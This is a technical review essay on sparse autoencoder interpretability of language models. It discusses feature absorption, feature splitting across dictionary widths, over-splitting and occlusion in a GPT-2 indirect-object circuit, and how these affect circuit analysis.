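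Across four types of sentence, fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the model's performance, while it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half. That comparison favours the latents too much, because the nodes include error nodes, each of which is a whole vector and can contain far more than a neuron. Performance collapsed when the team removed the residual-stream error nodes. The neuron baseline has also improved. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reused the agreement benchmark with newer dictionaries. Li and Subramani (2026) cite it in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* as evidence that circuits of MLP neurons are just as sparse as circuits of latents.

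The circuit that Marks and colleagues interpreted was much less faithful. It covers sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like", where a relative clause separates the subject from its verb. They raised the threshold to keep the labelling manageable, which left 86 nodes and a faithfulness of 0.21. Their account of the mechanism is plausible: some latents detect the subject's number, others detect the start of the clause, and others promote the matching verb form. But the nodes behind that account recover only about a fifth of the performance. Removing just a few nodes from their circuits eliminated the model's performance on the agreement tasks, which shows that the model needs those nodes but doesn't show that they are sufficient.

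Averaging effects across words is a problem when absorption is common. Suppose a task has 100 S words and a single latent has an effect of 1 on each. The "starts with S" latent has this effect on 80 words, and a different merged latent has it on each of the other 20. The main latent's average effect is then 0.8 and each merged latent's is 0.01, so a threshold of 0.1 keeps only the main latent in the circuit. If latents outside the circuit are set to their average values over words with all sorts of initial letters, the merged latents are practically switched off. The circuit then works perfectly on 80 words and fails completely on 20, but its faithfulness of 0.8 makes it look like a good circuit with a bit of noise. Chanin and colleagues warn that, because of absorption, a circuit may need many more latents than researchers expect.

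The faithfulness figures for the agreement task may also not reflect some of this damage. Marks and colleagues measured faithfulness only from layer 2 onwards, because components in the earliest layers tend to handle particular tokens and the test sentences contained different words. This is reasonable for studying how agreement works in general, but it leaves many word-specific latents out of the test, and absorbing latents are usually word-specific.

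### The largest contributor is missing on one prompt in five

In a small 2025 experiment, researchers looked for such omissions in the first-letter task, using Gemma-2-2B and a public dictionary of about 16,000 latents for the residual stream at layer 5. Every prompt ended on a word beginning with "E", and the score was again the output for the correct letter relative to the other 25. They estimated each latent's contribution as its coefficient times the slope of the score.

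On average over 5,000 prompts, two latents, 16070 and 13484, contributed about ten times as much as any other. A sparse circuit for the task would therefore keep these two and set the rest to their averages. On about 20% of the individual prompts, however, including one that ended on the token "Env", a different latent contributed the most.

The 20% is the share of prompts on which a two-latent account leaves out the largest estimated contribution, which is a serious omission in an explanation. Absorption could produce a rate that high, since Shi and colleagues put the highest average absorption rates in Chanin and colleagues' survey of dictionaries at about 0.35. The two-latent circuit would not necessarily give the wrong answer on a fifth of the prompts, however. The researchers inferred what the circuit would contain but didn't report its faithfulness. If the main latents contribute 2.0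 and 1.9 on some prompt and an outsider contributes 2.1, the prompt counts as a failure even though the circuit keeps most of the signal. The omitted latents would also still supply some of the "E" signal if their average values came from these same prompts, because the correct answer was always "E". In the example with 100 words, the 20 merged latents at their averages would together supply 0.2 on every word.

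### Why simple absorption is a poor fit

The researchers next compared decoder directions. If a missing latent had absorbed "starts with E" from the two main latents, its direction should partly resemble theirs. They counted a resemblance when the missing latent's cosine similarity with at least one main latent was 0.025 or more. Only 6% of the failures met this threshold, compared with nearly a quarter of all latents in the dictionary.

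The "short" case shows roughly what absorption would look like on this test. Latent 1085 has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the S probe, and latent 6510 has about 0.6. If the two latents' directions have nothing else in common, their similarity with each other is about 0.12 × 0.6 = 0.07, nearly three times the threshold of 0.025. To fall below the threshold, an absorbing latent would need a similarity of less than about 0.04 with the letter direction. It would then have to fire more than 14 times as strongly as the main latent to contribute as much of that direction, whereas 1085 fires about five times as strongly. This could happen on some words, but it's unlikely to explain 94% of the failures.

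The threshold of 0.025 is very low. Chanin and colleagues used the same value, but they applied it to the similarity with a probe and also required a large ablation effect. Activations in Gemma-2-2B have 2,304 dimensions, so the cosine similarity of two random directions typically differs from zero by about $1/\sqrt{2304} \approx 0.021$. About 22% of random directions would therefore reach 0.025 with at least one of two given latents by chance. The dictionary's "nearly a quarter" is roughly this chance rate, so passing the test would have been poor evidence for absorption, though failing it is more informative.

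The failures resembled the main latents even less often than chance would predict, but we shouldn't conclude much from that, because the 6% is a share of prompts and the same latent can be the largest contributor on many prompts. If 15 latents accounted equally for all the failures, 6% would correspond to one of them, whereas chance would predict about three.

The test could also miss absorption. The researchers chose the two main latents for their effect on the answer and did not check them against a probe for "starts with E". If these latents raise the score mostly through some other direction, a latent that had absorbed the first letter would not necessarily resemble them.

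### Other explanations and a test between them

The researchers suggested that the missing latents might be back-ups, which promote "E" on the words where the main latents don't. They reasoned that the encoder rows of such latents would need to be nearly at right angles to those of the main latents, since otherwise both would tend to fire on the same words, and they proposed searching for such pairs. That search wouldn't do much to distinguish back-ups from absorption, which also produces dissimilar encoder rows. In Chanin and colleagues' proof, the parent and child have encoder rows $s - \delta c$ and $c$. With full absorption, the cosine similarity of these rows is −0.71, while that of the decoder directions is +0.71. Back-ups and absorbing latents would both take over on words that the main latents miss, but they differ in whether they supply the same letter direction.

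A more speculative suggestion was "absorption by attribution", in which the main latents keep firing but another latent takes over their effect on the output. The researchers doubted this because the sparsity penalty depends on which latents fire and how strongly, so moving an effect from one latent to another would not reduce that penalty. Their objection holds for the dictionary, but a latent's estimated contribution also depends on the slope of the score, which the rest of the model determines and which varies between prompts. A main latent could therefore fire as usual but have a smaller estimated contribution because of how later layers use it.

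They concluded overall that the model's computation may be diffuse, with entirely different pathways for different words. Near-orthogonal decoder directions are weak evidence for that, because two latents that look unrelated can feed the same next step. For example, a later latent with encoder row (0.6, 0.8) gets 0.6 from a unit of (1, 0) and 0.8 from a unit of (0, 1), although those directions are at right angles.

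Better evidence for diffuse circuits comes from Li and Subramani, who built a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts per task, in six tasks. They measured the share of each prompt's circuit made up of units found in at least half of the circuits for that task. Under one of their two attribution methods, the median share across five models was 88.6% when the units were whole attention heads and MLP blocks, and 3.9% when they were single neurons. Circuits of SAE latents, which they tested only in Gemma-2-2B, were only slightly more consistent than neuron circuits. Neurons don't come from a trained dictionary, so absorption can't explain why neuron circuits vary so much. Some of what is missing from the "E" circuit may likewise come from describing a varied computation with the few units that matter most on average, rather than from the dictionary.

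The ranking of latents could also be wrong. The "E" experiment estimated each latent's importance from a single slope. Li and Subramani note that such estimates are unreliable where the slope is close to zero, because an important unit then gets a low score. Marks and colleagues found single-slope estimates accurate for most latents in Pythia-70M, but too low in the early layers of the residual stream.

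An experiment could distinguish between these explanations with tools that Chanin and colleagues already used on "short". For each failure, researchers would check that a probe detects the "E" at the word's token, record whether the main latents fire there, and ablate the largest contributor. They would then remove the probe direction from that latent and ablate it again.

| Explanation | Main latents on the missed word | Effect of ablating the top latent | Effect after removing the "E" direction from it |
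|---|---|---|---|
| Absorption | Silent or faint | Large | Small |
| Back-up using a different direction | Silent or faint | Large | Large |
| Main latents fire but count for less | Active | Large | Large or small |
| Wrong estimate | Silent or active | Small | Small |

Researchers could also repeat the experiment with dictionaries of different sparsity. Chanin and colleagues found less absorption in denser dictionaries (those with a higher L0), so if absorption causes the gap in the circuit, the gap should shrink as L0 rises. If the model itself computes the first letter in different ways for different words, there is no obvious reason for the gap to shrink.

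## The same activations divided by small and large dictionaries

Changing a dictionary's width changes how it divides the activations. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) first reported this effect in *Towards Monosemanticity*. They trained dictionaries of several widths on the activations of the 512 MLP neurons in a one-layer language model. The dictionary with 512 latents had one that responded to base64, a way of writing binary data as letters and digits. The dictionary with 4,096 latents had three, and the dictionary with 16,384 had many more. They called this feature splitting.

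In the middle dictionary, one latent fired mostly on letters in base64, another on digits in base64, and the third on base64 strings that encode ordinary text. The first two promoted nearly the same next tokens, except that the digit latent promoted digits much less. This is consistent with how the tokenizer works: it joins neighbouring digits into one token, so a lone digit is never followed by another. The finer latents therefore picked up a distinction that matters for the model's predictions.

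Bricken and colleagues conjectured that dictionary learning with unlimited width would return an ideal set of units. In this picture, similar units lie close together, and a small dictionary covers each cluster with a single, more general latent. The exact width would then matter little, and a circuit built on a small dictionary would be correct but less specific.

They also saw a reason for doubt in their larger dictionaries, which had hundreds of latents for "the" in different kinds of text, such as "the" in physics. A model could represent "the" and "physics" separately and add the two directions, or it could have one direction for the pair. The sparsity penalty favours a latent for the pair in either case. But a direction for the pair could also be useful to the model, because it can promote exactly the nouns that follow "the" in physics. Adding separate directions can only promote words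 that tend to follow "the" and words that are common in physics. The team thought that the model probably did have directions for such pairs to some extent.

### Moving latents between dictionaries

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether wider dictionaries approach a set of "canonical" units, meaning a unique and complete list of parts that cannot be broken down further. They trained eight dictionaries on layer 8 of GPT-2 small, with between 768 and 98,304 latents.

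Their first method, stitching, adds a latent from a large dictionary to a small one and checks whether the reconstruction improves. This is possible because a reconstruction is a sum of contributions from individual latents. Suppose an activation is $b + g$, where $b$ and $g$ are orthogonal unit vectors, and the small dictionary recovers only $b$. Its squared error is 1. Adding a latent for $g$ reduces the error to 0, but adding a second latent for $b$ instead gives $2b$ and raises the error to 2. The latent for $g$ is a *novel latent*. The second latent for $b$ is a *reconstruction latent*, which can replace its counterpart in the small dictionary but shouldn't be added alongside it.

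Testing every combination would take too much computation, so the team sorted latents by decoder direction. A latent counted as novel if its cosine similarity with every latent in the small dictionary was below 0.7. Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 were novel relative to the smallest. Adding these novel latents to the smallest dictionary cut its error by almost 10%. The full 1,536-latent dictionary had an error about 18% lower than the smallest dictionary's, so the novel latents accounted for roughly half of the improvement.

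One novel latent responds to the phrase "make sure". Its closest counterparts in the 768-latent dictionary have a cosine similarity to it of only about 0.3. The small dictionary's error is 3.29 on inputs where this latent fires and 2.70 elsewhere, a gap of 0.59. The larger dictionary's gap is 0.29. The small dictionary seems to miss some information entirely rather than represent it coarsely.

The cosine rule can also give false positives. A latent that combines three orthogonal directions equally has a cosine similarity of $1/\sqrt3 \approx 0.58$ with each, so it counts as novel even if the small dictionary already contains all three. Adding such a latent would count the same information twice, so it can't explain the fall in error. Some of the 657 may be like this. The cut-off also depends on the model. The team lowered it to 0.4 for two Gemma-2-2B dictionaries with about 16,000 and 33,000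 latents.

Even so, width accounts for most of the mismatch. Between GPT-2 dictionaries of equal width, 94% of latents had a match above 0.7, while 57% of the 1,536 latents had one in the smallest dictionary.

### Latents with more than one parent

A wider dictionary can do more than divide latents more finely, so dictionaries of increasing width do not always form a tree in which each fine latent descends from a single coarse one. Bricken and colleagues noticed latents that merged as well as split, and Leask and colleagues later found latents in the larger dictionary that closely resembled several latents in the smaller one.

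They illustrate this with coloured shapes. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary can have six latents, one for each colour and each shape, and needs two active latents to describe a blue square. A larger dictionary can have nine latents, one for every pair, and needs only one active latent. If "blue" and "square" are orthogonal unit directions, both present at strength 1, merging them reduces the sparsity penalty by as much as merging "short" with "starts with S" did.

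The merger for "short", however, reduces the penalty only because the word always starts with S. Merging blue and square reduces it even when the two are completely independent, provided that the dictionary has a spare latent for each combination, and a wider dictionary has more spare latents.

"Blue square" descends equally from "blue" and "square", so the latents can't be arranged in a tree. The nine-latent dictionary also has no latent for blue in general, so it isn't simply a more detailed version of the smaller one. Suppose a later latent reads only the colour. As with "short", its incoming edge on a blue square has the correct weight of 1, but the label "blue square" suggests that the shape matters. If an analyst averages over equal numbers of blue squares, circles and triangles, each of the three blue latents has an average effect of 1/3. A threshold of 0.5 would remove all three,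 although it would keep a single "blue" latent.

### Taking a latent apart

Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations in trained dictionaries by training a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first. This *meta-SAE* reconstructs each of the 49,152 directions in a GPT-2 dictionary from about four of its 2,304 *meta-latents*.

The decompositions are often easy to interpret:

| Latent | Some of its meta-latents |
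|---|---|
| Albert Einstein | scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, words starting with a capital E |
| Rugby | sports activities, sports leagues, Ireland, words starting with R |
| Android operating system | mobile phones, operating systems, Californian cities |

Absorption would produce first-letter components like those in the "Einstein" and "Rugby" latents, but proving it would also require showing that the general first-letter latents don't activate on those words.

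To test the decompositions, the team gave GPT-4o-mini descriptions of the meta-latents active on a latent and asked which of five descriptions fitted that latent. It chose correctly for 73% of 1,000 latents, compared with 20% expected by chance. The four wrong options described random latents, so a rough match of topic would often be enough to pick the right one.

The meta-latents also resembled latents from ordinary dictionaries of about the same size. When the team replaced each meta-latent's direction with the nearest direction from such a dictionary and retrained the encoder, reconstruction got only slightly worse. This is fairly strong evidence that latents in large dictionaries share components that small dictionaries represent separately.

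The meta-SAE result is weaker evidence that the large dictionary's latents are only combinations. The meta-SAE explained 55% of the variance in their decoder directions, and the remaining 45% could include whatever is specific to Einstein. Related concepts could also share components because the model uses them in similar ways, which is how Bricken and colleagues explained clusters of similar latents. Decomposing decoder directions can't distinguish a true unit that lies near related units from a composite made by the sparsity penalty. Ablating individual components, as in the experiment that removed the S direction from the latent for "short", would be a better test.

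Practical tests didn't identify a best width either. When the team classified text using the single most useful latent, the effect of width varied across the eight datasets. In a test of removing one concept without disturbing others, larger dictionaries generally did worse, though not at every increase in width. The team recommends trying several widths and choosing one for the task. That is sensible for classification, where the researcher can check the answers, but harder to apply to circuits, because the researcher doesn't know the correct circuit in advance.

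### When a split does harm

Some splits hardly matter. For example, Chanin and colleagues found separate latents for a lowercase "l" and an uppercase "L". Both are easy to recognise, and together they recover the general concept.

The team detected this split with *k-sparse probing*, the same test that picks out a letter's main latents. For "L", F1 rose sharply when the classifier could use a second latent, which suggests that the two latents cover different parts of one concept. Suppose 60 of 100 L words begin with a lowercase letter and 40 with a capital, and each latent fires on all the words of one kind and no others. The lowercase latent alone has an F1 of 0.75, and the two together have an F1 of 1.

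Absorption raises F1 much less on this test. If a main latent fires on 95 of the 100 words and five other latents each fire on one of the rest, adding one of the five raises F1 only from 0.974 to 0.980, a gain well below the 0.03 that Chanin and colleagues required.

The test can also miss most of a concept that has split into many small pieces. Bricken and colleagues found many latents for the token "P", each for a different context. If 50 latents each catch a different 2% of a concept with no false positives, the first eight each raise F1 by more than 0.03, but the ninth raises it by slightly less than 0.03. An analyst who stopped after the eighth would have found 16% of the concept.

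*Interpretability as Compression* offers a criterion for splits that create a latent for a combination. Let concepts A and B be present with probabilities $p_A$ and $p_B$, and both together with probability $p_{AB}$. One dictionary has a latent for A and a latent for B. The other has three latents, for A alone, B alone and both, where the direction for "both" is just the sum of the other two. The reconstructions are identical, but the average numbers of active latents are

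$$p_A + p_B \quad\text{and}\quad p_A + p_B - p_{AB}.$$

The split dictionary is sparser whenever A and B ever occur together. To find the description length, let $H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$, the average number of bits needed to report whether a latent with firing probability $p$ is on. If each latent is reported separately, the two dictionaries need

$$H(p_A) + H(p_B) \quad\text{and}\quad H(p_A - p_{AB}) + H(p_B - p_{AB}) + H(p_{AB}).$$

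With $p_A = p_B = 0.1$, these formulas give:

| Probability of both | Active latents, separate | Active latents, split | Bits, separate | Bits, split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.010 (independent) | 0.200 | 0.190 | 0.938 | 0.954 |
| 0.025 | 0.200 | 0.175 | 0.938 | 0.937 |
| 0.080 | 0.200 | 0.120 | 0.938 | 0.685 |

The description-length criterion rejects the split for independent concepts, while a rule based on sparsity would accept it. At these rates, however, the criterion starts to favour the split when the correlation between A and B is only about 0.17, so it would permit many combinations of related concepts.

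The same paper applied the criterion to SAEs trained on images of handwritten digits, all with the same reconstruction error. Very wide and sparse dictionaries had latents that looked like whole digits from the training set, while narrow and dense ones had latents for small fragments. The dictionary with the shortest description had latents resembling pen strokes, which can be reused across digits.

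A short description still isn't evidence of how a model computes. In the two-concept example, the activation contains nothing for the pair beyond its two parts, so a latent for the pair adds no information. If the model had a separate direction for "the" in physics, latents for "the" and "physics" would leave an error whenever the two occurred together. That error would be a reason to accept the split, even if the description became longer.

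### Latents that persist

The same activations can have several valid decompositions, as *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (Chen, Sheen and colleagues, 2025) points out, so a claim to have found the true parts depends on assumptions about the data. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) states assumptions under which true parts, or atoms, exist and ordinary dictionaries find them.

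They prove that no dictionary can describe the activations exactly with fewer active latents than the atoms require. The theorem assumes that atoms occur in every combination and with varied strengths, so it does not cover the coloured shapes, where nine latents for pairs reduce the number active from two to one. A "blue square" latent contains blue and square in a fixed ratio. If blue is present at strength 1 and square at 0.5, the latent can at best rebuild both at 0.75, with a squared error of 0.125. Composite latents therefore reconstruct activations less accurately when the strengths of their parts vary independently.

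A second theorem concerns dictionaries that are too small to contain every atom. If $p_i$ is the probability that atom $i$ is present, a dictionary with $m$ latents recovers that atom whenever

$$p_i \ge C \sum_{j>m} p_j,$$

where the atoms are numbered from most to least common and $C$ is a constant. In other words, the dictionary recovers atoms that are common enough compared with everything it has no room for. As the width grows, the sum shrinks and the list of recovered atoms gets longer. The theorem requires the right sparsity setting and a dictionary with close to the lowest possible error. It also excludes atoms that always occur together, although a further theorem covers parent–child hierarchies.

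If the theory is right, many latents in small dictionaries should also appear in all larger ones. Peng and colleagues tested this by training TopK SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 latents on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector. In the dictionaries with 4,096 latents, 72.6% of decoder directions for one model and 69.4% for the other matched a direction in every larger dictionary with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. More common latents were more likely to persist.

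That is good evidence against the idea that wider dictionaries replace general latents with ever narrower ones. It contradicts Leask and colleagues less than it may seem to, because they studied where the latents of a large dictionary come from, while Peng and colleagues studied what happens to those of a small one. The 72.6% amounts to about 3,000 directions, or 2.3% of the largest dictionary, so composite latents could still be common among the other 98%.

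A latent can also keep its direction but stop firing on part of its concept. In one of the models, Peng and colleagues followed the latent for texts with the prefix "a". For each longer prefix, the table gives the share of texts on which that latent fired.

| Width | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| 2,048 | 1.00 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| 131,072 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.98 |

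At a width of 2,048, separate latents for "ab", "ap" and "as" fired instead, and each also contained part of the "a" direction, which is the pattern of absorption. The "a" latent's direction had barely changed, though, so comparing decoder directions would count it as persistent. The share of latents that persisted from the 4,096-latent dictionaries fell to 59.7% for this model and 66.4% for the other once the team compared latents by when they fired.

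The general latent recovered in the largest dictionary, but that dictionary also had a looser sparsity limit, with 128 active latents per text compared with 32 in the dictionaries with up to 4,096 latents. When the team gave the smaller dictionaries the same limit as the largest, the dip disappeared. They concluded that overly strict sparsity limits may be the main cause of splitting. This agrees with Chanin and colleagues' finding that absorption falls as L0 rises, but it gives little reason to think that increasing width alone will fix the problem.

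With the looser limit, parents and children can also coexist. The largest dictionary for one model contained 114,762 parent–child pairs, including ones linking "music", "jazz" and "John Coltrane". Dorrell's proof that an optimal dictionary cannot contain nested latents doesn't apply, because it depends on a penalty on coefficients, which TopK does not use.

It is unclear whether these results carry over to circuit analysis, because an embedding summarises a whole text, while a circuit uses activations at individual tokens and layers. Peng and colleagues suggest the residual stream as a natural next place to test the theory.

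### Comparing models through their dictionaries

Differences in how dictionaries divide activations can also look like differences between models. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) studies latents through the model's weights, without running the model on any text. One of its tests looks for *query specialists*, latents that direct the next layer's attention towards a small set of other latents.

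An attention head compares a query from one token position with keys from the positions it can attend to. Liu and Deng compute the query each latent's decoder direction would produce, score it against the keys all the latents would produce, and convert the scores into shares of attention. A latent is a query specialist if, in at least one head, its ten highest-scoring keys receive more than 95% of the attention. On average across layers, 53.82% of latents were query specialists in Gemma-2-9B and 39.54% in Gemma-2-2B, but 9.75% in Llama-3.1-8B.

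Liu and Deng suggest splitting as one of four possible causes of the gap between Llama and Gemma-2-9B, so the gap may not mean that attention in Llama is less specialised. The Llama dictionary has 32,768 latents and the Gemma-2-9B dictionary has 16,384. Liu and Deng suppose that a large dictionary divides a direction $x$ into two latents with directions $\alpha x$ and $(1-\alpha)x$, where $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1. The first latent's attention scores are then $\alpha$ times those of an unsplit latent, so it is less likely to pass.

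This derivation omits a step in their method, which first normalises each decoder direction to a standard length. After that step, $\alpha x$ and $x$ give the same scores. Splitting can still lower the scores if the new latents point in different directions. Suppose ten keys respond only to "blue" and score 12 for a pure "blue" latent, while the other 16,374 keys score 0. The ten keys then receive 99% of the attention. A "blue square" latent of the same length has a component along "blue" that is only 0.71 times as long, so the ten keys' scores fall to about 8.5 and their share of the attention falls to 75%. The "blue square" latent fails the test, although its blue component still matters to the head.

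The other suggested causes are the larger dictionary, which lowers the percentage if the number of specialists stays the same; tougher competition among more keys; and the restriction to the next layer's attention. Dictionary size can't explain the whole gap, since 9.75% of the Llama dictionary is about 3,200 latents and 53.82% of the Gemma-2-9B dictionary is about 8,800. Relaxing the threshold from 95% to 25% raises the shares to 28.83% for Llama and 79.73% for Gemma-2-9B. The ratio between them falls from about 5.5 to 2.8, which is consistent with many Llama latents being diluted specialists, but the difference grows from 44 to 51 percentage points.

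The latents that pass do affect attention. When Liu and Deng set one to zero, the attention pattern in the relevant head changed more than when they set a comparable latent to zero, in at least 93% of pairs at every layer tested. But these experiments don't show how many specialists the test misses. To measure the effect of splitting, researchers could repeat the test on dictionaries of different widths trained on the same layer of one model, with the same L0. Any change in the pass rate would then come from the dictionaries, because the model's attention weights would be the same.

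## A known GPT-2 circuit tested against dictionary features

Dictionaries of different widths divide the same activations differently, but comparing them doesn't show which division matches the model. To test this, researchers need a behaviour whose variables they already know from other evidence. In the best-studied case, GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary".

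### The circuit and its three variables

Researchers call the task indirect object identification. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced it to 26 attention heads in seven classes by intervening on the heads directly, without a learned dictionary. In outline, some heads detect that "John" occurs twice. The S-inhibition heads pass this information to the final token, "to", where it reduces the name mover heads' attention to "John". The name movers therefore copy "Mary" to the output.

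Three variables describe a prompt: the repeated name (S, here John), the other name (IO, here Mary) and whether the IO name comes first or second (Pos). Researchers measure performance by the logit difference, the model's score for the IO name minus its score for the S name. It averages about 3.3.

Wang and colleagues acknowledged gaps in their account, but a retest in *The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026) supports part of it. Among heads at the final token, the smallest set to reach a sufficiency threshold of 0.9 consisted of three of the four S-inhibition heads, and no pair scored above 0.466.

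### A dictionary made from labels

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, used the three variables to set a standard for SAEs. For each place in the circuit they built a supervised dictionary, with one vector for each value of each variable. The vector for "IO is Mary" is the average activation $a$ over prompts with that value, minus the average over all prompts:

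$$u_{\text{IO=Mary}} = \mathbb{E}[a \mid \text{IO=Mary}] - \mathbb{E}[a].$$

The reconstruction of an activation is the overall average activation plus three vectors, one for each variable. Changing Mary to Mike means subtracting the vector for Mary and adding the vector for Mike.

The dictionary is a useful standard only if the model uses these variables. To check, the team compared each edit with a direct replacement, in which they inserted the activation from a real prompt about Mike. Wherever the comparison was informative, the model predicted the same next token in more than 80% of cases. (Edits to the S name were hard to judge, because doing nothing often gave the same prediction.)

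The team also tried using a prompt's first, second and third names as the variables, but this gave a poor approximation. They then gave every name separate vectors for first and second position, which would have suited a model that stored name and position together. The resulting dictionary largely reproduced the original, with the same order direction added to the vectors for different names. This is good evidence that the model represents order separately from the names.

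### How the SAEs scored

Makelov and colleagues trained two kinds of SAE on the same parts of the circuit. Task SAEs learned from 20,000 prompts of this type and had 1,024 latents in the main experiments. General SAEs learned from web text and had 8,192 latents. The team scored both on approximation, control and interpretability.

The approximation test replaced activations with their reconstructions and measured the logit difference. Most task SAEs recovered over 80% of this difference with fewer than 25 active latents, relative to a baseline that replaced the activation with its average. The supervised dictionaries recovered more with three active latents, and general SAEs recovered clearly less than task SAEs.

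To test control, they tried to change one variable by removing a few latents and adding a few from the activation they wanted to imitate. An algorithm chose the latents separately for each prompt. They also tracked how much of the reconstruction each edit removed, because an edit that replaced everything would trivially succeed. Editing two to six latents in task SAEs could change the order and, to a small extent, the IO name. General SAEs often needed edits to 32 or more latents, and performed about as well as task SAEs whose decoder directions had been frozen at random values.

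The SAEs did better on interpretability. Many latents in both sorts of SAE matched a simple description of the prompt, as measured by F1, and keeping only the latents with an F1 of at least 0.6 often preserved much of the model's performance. But the descriptions did not always correspond to single values of the variables. For example, one latent responded to 23 different IO names, 12 of which begin with E.

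The poor control scores depended partly on the training method. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), the conference version of the same paper, added TopK SAEs and gated SAEs, which compute separately whether a latent fires and how strongly. Trained on the task, both came close to the supervised dictionaries when the team swapped one latent for another. But in a test with a different small model and TopK SAEs trained on that model's general training text, changing as many as eight latents still fell short of the supervised edit.

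### The order variable in ten or more pieces

A dictionary can get a good control score without having a latent for the variable. The algorithm chooses latents separately for each prompt, so an edit can succeed even if every prompt needs a different latent. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) found in a follow-up, *SAEs Discover Meaningful Features in the IOI Task*, that latents resembled the supervised vectors for IO names fairly well but resembled those for order much less. They suspected that the SAEs had split the order variable.

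They had already seen such a split in one name mover, head 0 of layer 10 (L10H0). They decomposed the head's attention scores using the supervised vectors and found that its query at the final token suppresses attention to both names, so L10H0 in effect relies on order alone to tell the names apart. Two supervised vectors represent this order, one for each value.

The task SAEs divided the order variable among ten or more latents. Each latent fired on a small set of prompts with the same order. The sets mostly did not overlap, and the team could find no clear meaning in any of them. They called this *over-splitting*. In the split between lowercase and capital "L", by contrast, each piece has an obvious label. Over-splitting occurred even though the SAE could have used those latents for other variables.

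A search based on F1 will miss such pieces, as with the many latents for the token "P". A latent that fires on a tenth of the prompts with one order, and on no other prompts, has an F1 of 0.18.

One possible explanation is that the SAEs had overfitted, learning accidents of the training run or the sample. Makelov and colleagues compared the order latents across random seeds and across training datasets, and both times found more similarity than chance would produce. Overfitting is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation. But latents for the same order already have something in common, so similarity above chance is weak evidence, and many of the latents could still differ from run to run.

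### Why more data does not help

A toy model provides a stronger argument. Each activation is a 100-dimensional vector, the sum of a centre, $\mu$ or $-\mu$ with equal probability, and random noise with a standard deviation of 1 in every dimension. Since $\mu$ has length 2, the activations form two clouds that are easy to tell apart. Two latents, along $\mu$ and $-\mu$, would describe which centre was chosen. An SAE with only two latents learned this solution over a range of sparsity penalties.

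The average squared length of an activation is $4 + 100 = 104$. The two ideal latents can reconstruct at most 5 of this (4 from $\mu$ and 1 from the noise along the same line), which leaves at least 99. With 1,000 latents, the SAE can get a lower loss by using the additional latents to match some of the remaining noise.

To show that the amount of data doesn't matter, the team built an SAE without training it. They drew 1,000 encoder rows at random from the same two clouds and scaled them down. Each latent got a decoder direction parallel to its encoder row and fired only if its score exceeded about 2.35. They estimated that, with unlimited data, this SAE would have a lower loss than the best two-latent solution across the penalties they tested. SAEs they trained on the toy data also used many latents.

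This construction produces much the same pattern as L10H0. If the rows are scaled to a tenth of their original length, the largest scale the team tried, a latent fires on roughly 3% of its own cloud and 0.4% of the other. Its firing is a fairly reliable sign of which cloud an activation came from, but the activations that trigger it otherwise share only a chance resemblance in their noise. More data can't remove the incentive to fit noise, because every activation contains it and matching it lowers the reconstruction loss.

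The toy model shows that the loss can favour over-splitting, but not that this happened in L10H0. Real queries contain names and other structured information as well as noise.

Makelov and colleagues also caution that over-splitting is not necessarily a failure of the SAE, since the sparsest description of the model's activations may not include the order variable. The toy model supports this, because its split solution has the lower loss. But the order variable still matters in GPT-2. A single pair of vectors is enough to edit the order, and those vectors account for how L10H0 distinguishes the names. A sparse description that omits the variable may be efficient, but it explains this head poorly.

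### A stronger concept hides a weaker one

The queries of L10H0 contain a second distortion, which the team named *occlusion*. They represent both the IO name and the S name, and ablating either changes the logit difference by about 0.5. But the SAEs learned clear latents for most IO names and for very few S names.

This was not a matter of poor settings. The team trained SAEs with 1,024 to 8,192 latents on 100,000 prompts, more than the roughly 93,000 possible combinations of the three variables, and varied the sparsity penalty a hundredfold. They counted a name as found if some latent detected it with an F1 of at least 0.5. At the most successful penalty, the results were:

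| Number of latents | IO names found | S names found |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 81% | 5% |
| 2,048 | 82% | 5% |
| 4,096 | 84% | 9% |
| 8,192 | 85% | 10% |

The likely cause is that the supervised vectors for IO names are slightly longer than those for S names. When the team subtracted a growing fraction of the IO vectors from the activations and retrained the SAE, the SAE learned fewer IO latents and more S latents. This intervention is better evidence than the difference in length alone, because it changes the suspected cause and leaves the S vectors unchanged.

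A calculation shows why a small difference in strength can matter. Suppose a concept has strength $m$ and a latent represents it with coefficient $z$, so that the loss is $(m-z)^2 + \lambda z$. The best coefficient is $m - \lambda/2$ (if that is positive), and using the latent rather than leaving it off reduces the loss by $(m-\lambda/2)^2$. With $\lambda = 1$, the reduction is 0.49 for a concept of strength 1.2 and 0.25 for one of strength 1, so a concept that is 20% stronger gives nearly twice the reduction. This can't be the full explanation, since S names remained rare at weaker penalties too.

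In a toy model with pairs of random vectors whose lengths matched those in L10H0, SAEs again found the stronger concepts more easily when the team required an F1 above 0.9. The gap shrank and eventually disappeared as they lowered the threshold, so some occluded concepts may have latents that match them only loosely.

Occlusion differs from absorption because neither concept implies the other. John can be the repeated name whether the other name is Mary or Mike.

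### What the circuit would get wrong

Makelov and colleagues did not trace a circuit through these latents, but the way the latents divide the prompts shows what errors such a circuit would likely contain. Suppose order contributes 1 to the difference between L10H0's attention to the two names, and for each order, ten latents each fire on a different tenth of the prompts. A circuit for one prompt would contain one of the ten latents, with the correct effect of 1 but no sensible label. The circuit for another prompt with the same order would contain a different latent nine times out of ten. An analyst comparing the two circuits could conclude that the model uses separate mechanisms for the two prompts, when it uses the same variable for both.

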